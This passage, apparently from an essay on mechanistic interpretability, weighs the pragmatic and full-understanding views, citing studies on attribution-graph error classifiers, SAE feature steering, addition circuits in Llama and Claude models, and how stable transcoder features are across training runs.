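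The classifier ranked a faulty arithmetic step above a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that didn't use graphs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. But to catch 95% of the errors, it would also flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing single features, which suggests that the graphs contain causes of the errors as well as signs.

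Supporters of full understanding can reply that a useful signal may fail without warning on new inputs. Zhao and colleagues' own results partly support this, since the signs of error differed considerably between kinds of reasoning. A classifier can also work well even if nobody understands why a dense graph is associated with a mistake.

Pragmatists can answer that naming features doesn't guarantee reliability either. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic feature steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They recommend prioritizing reliable prediction and control of the model's output over interpreting its internal representations.

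In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued more sceptically that the behaviour of large models will not reduce to compact mechanisms. Even addition gives this view some support. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining many rough rules instead of following one procedure, and in the smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit sums.

One reply is that the length of such a list depends on the units it counts. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues traced base-10 addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. That count isn't directly comparable to the longer list, which covers a whole model, but together they show that a large dictionary can make a mechanism look more complicated than it is.

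In a joint overview on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath give another reply by comparing the study of AI models to biology. Organisms also have mechanisms that nobody designed, and biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without a compact theory of the whole animal. A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that such explanations will ever cover most of what a model does.

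Measuring how quickly an explanation has to grow as it becomes more accurate could narrow the disagreement. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiment, giving a transcoder about 30 times as many features only about doubled the number that reappeared in a second run. The larger transcoder had 22,000 such features, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units. Someone hoping for full understanding can take this as a sign that the number of real units is manageable, while a sceptic can point out that the unstable features still account for most of the activity.

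Even 22,000 features form about 242 million pairs. Changing 16 SAE features at a time had nearly additive effects, which suggests that most pairs may matter little, but those experiments changed only one token position, mostly in late layers. Repeating the experiments in early layers and at several positions, with the features that reappear across training runs, would show whether the number of interactions that matter stays small.
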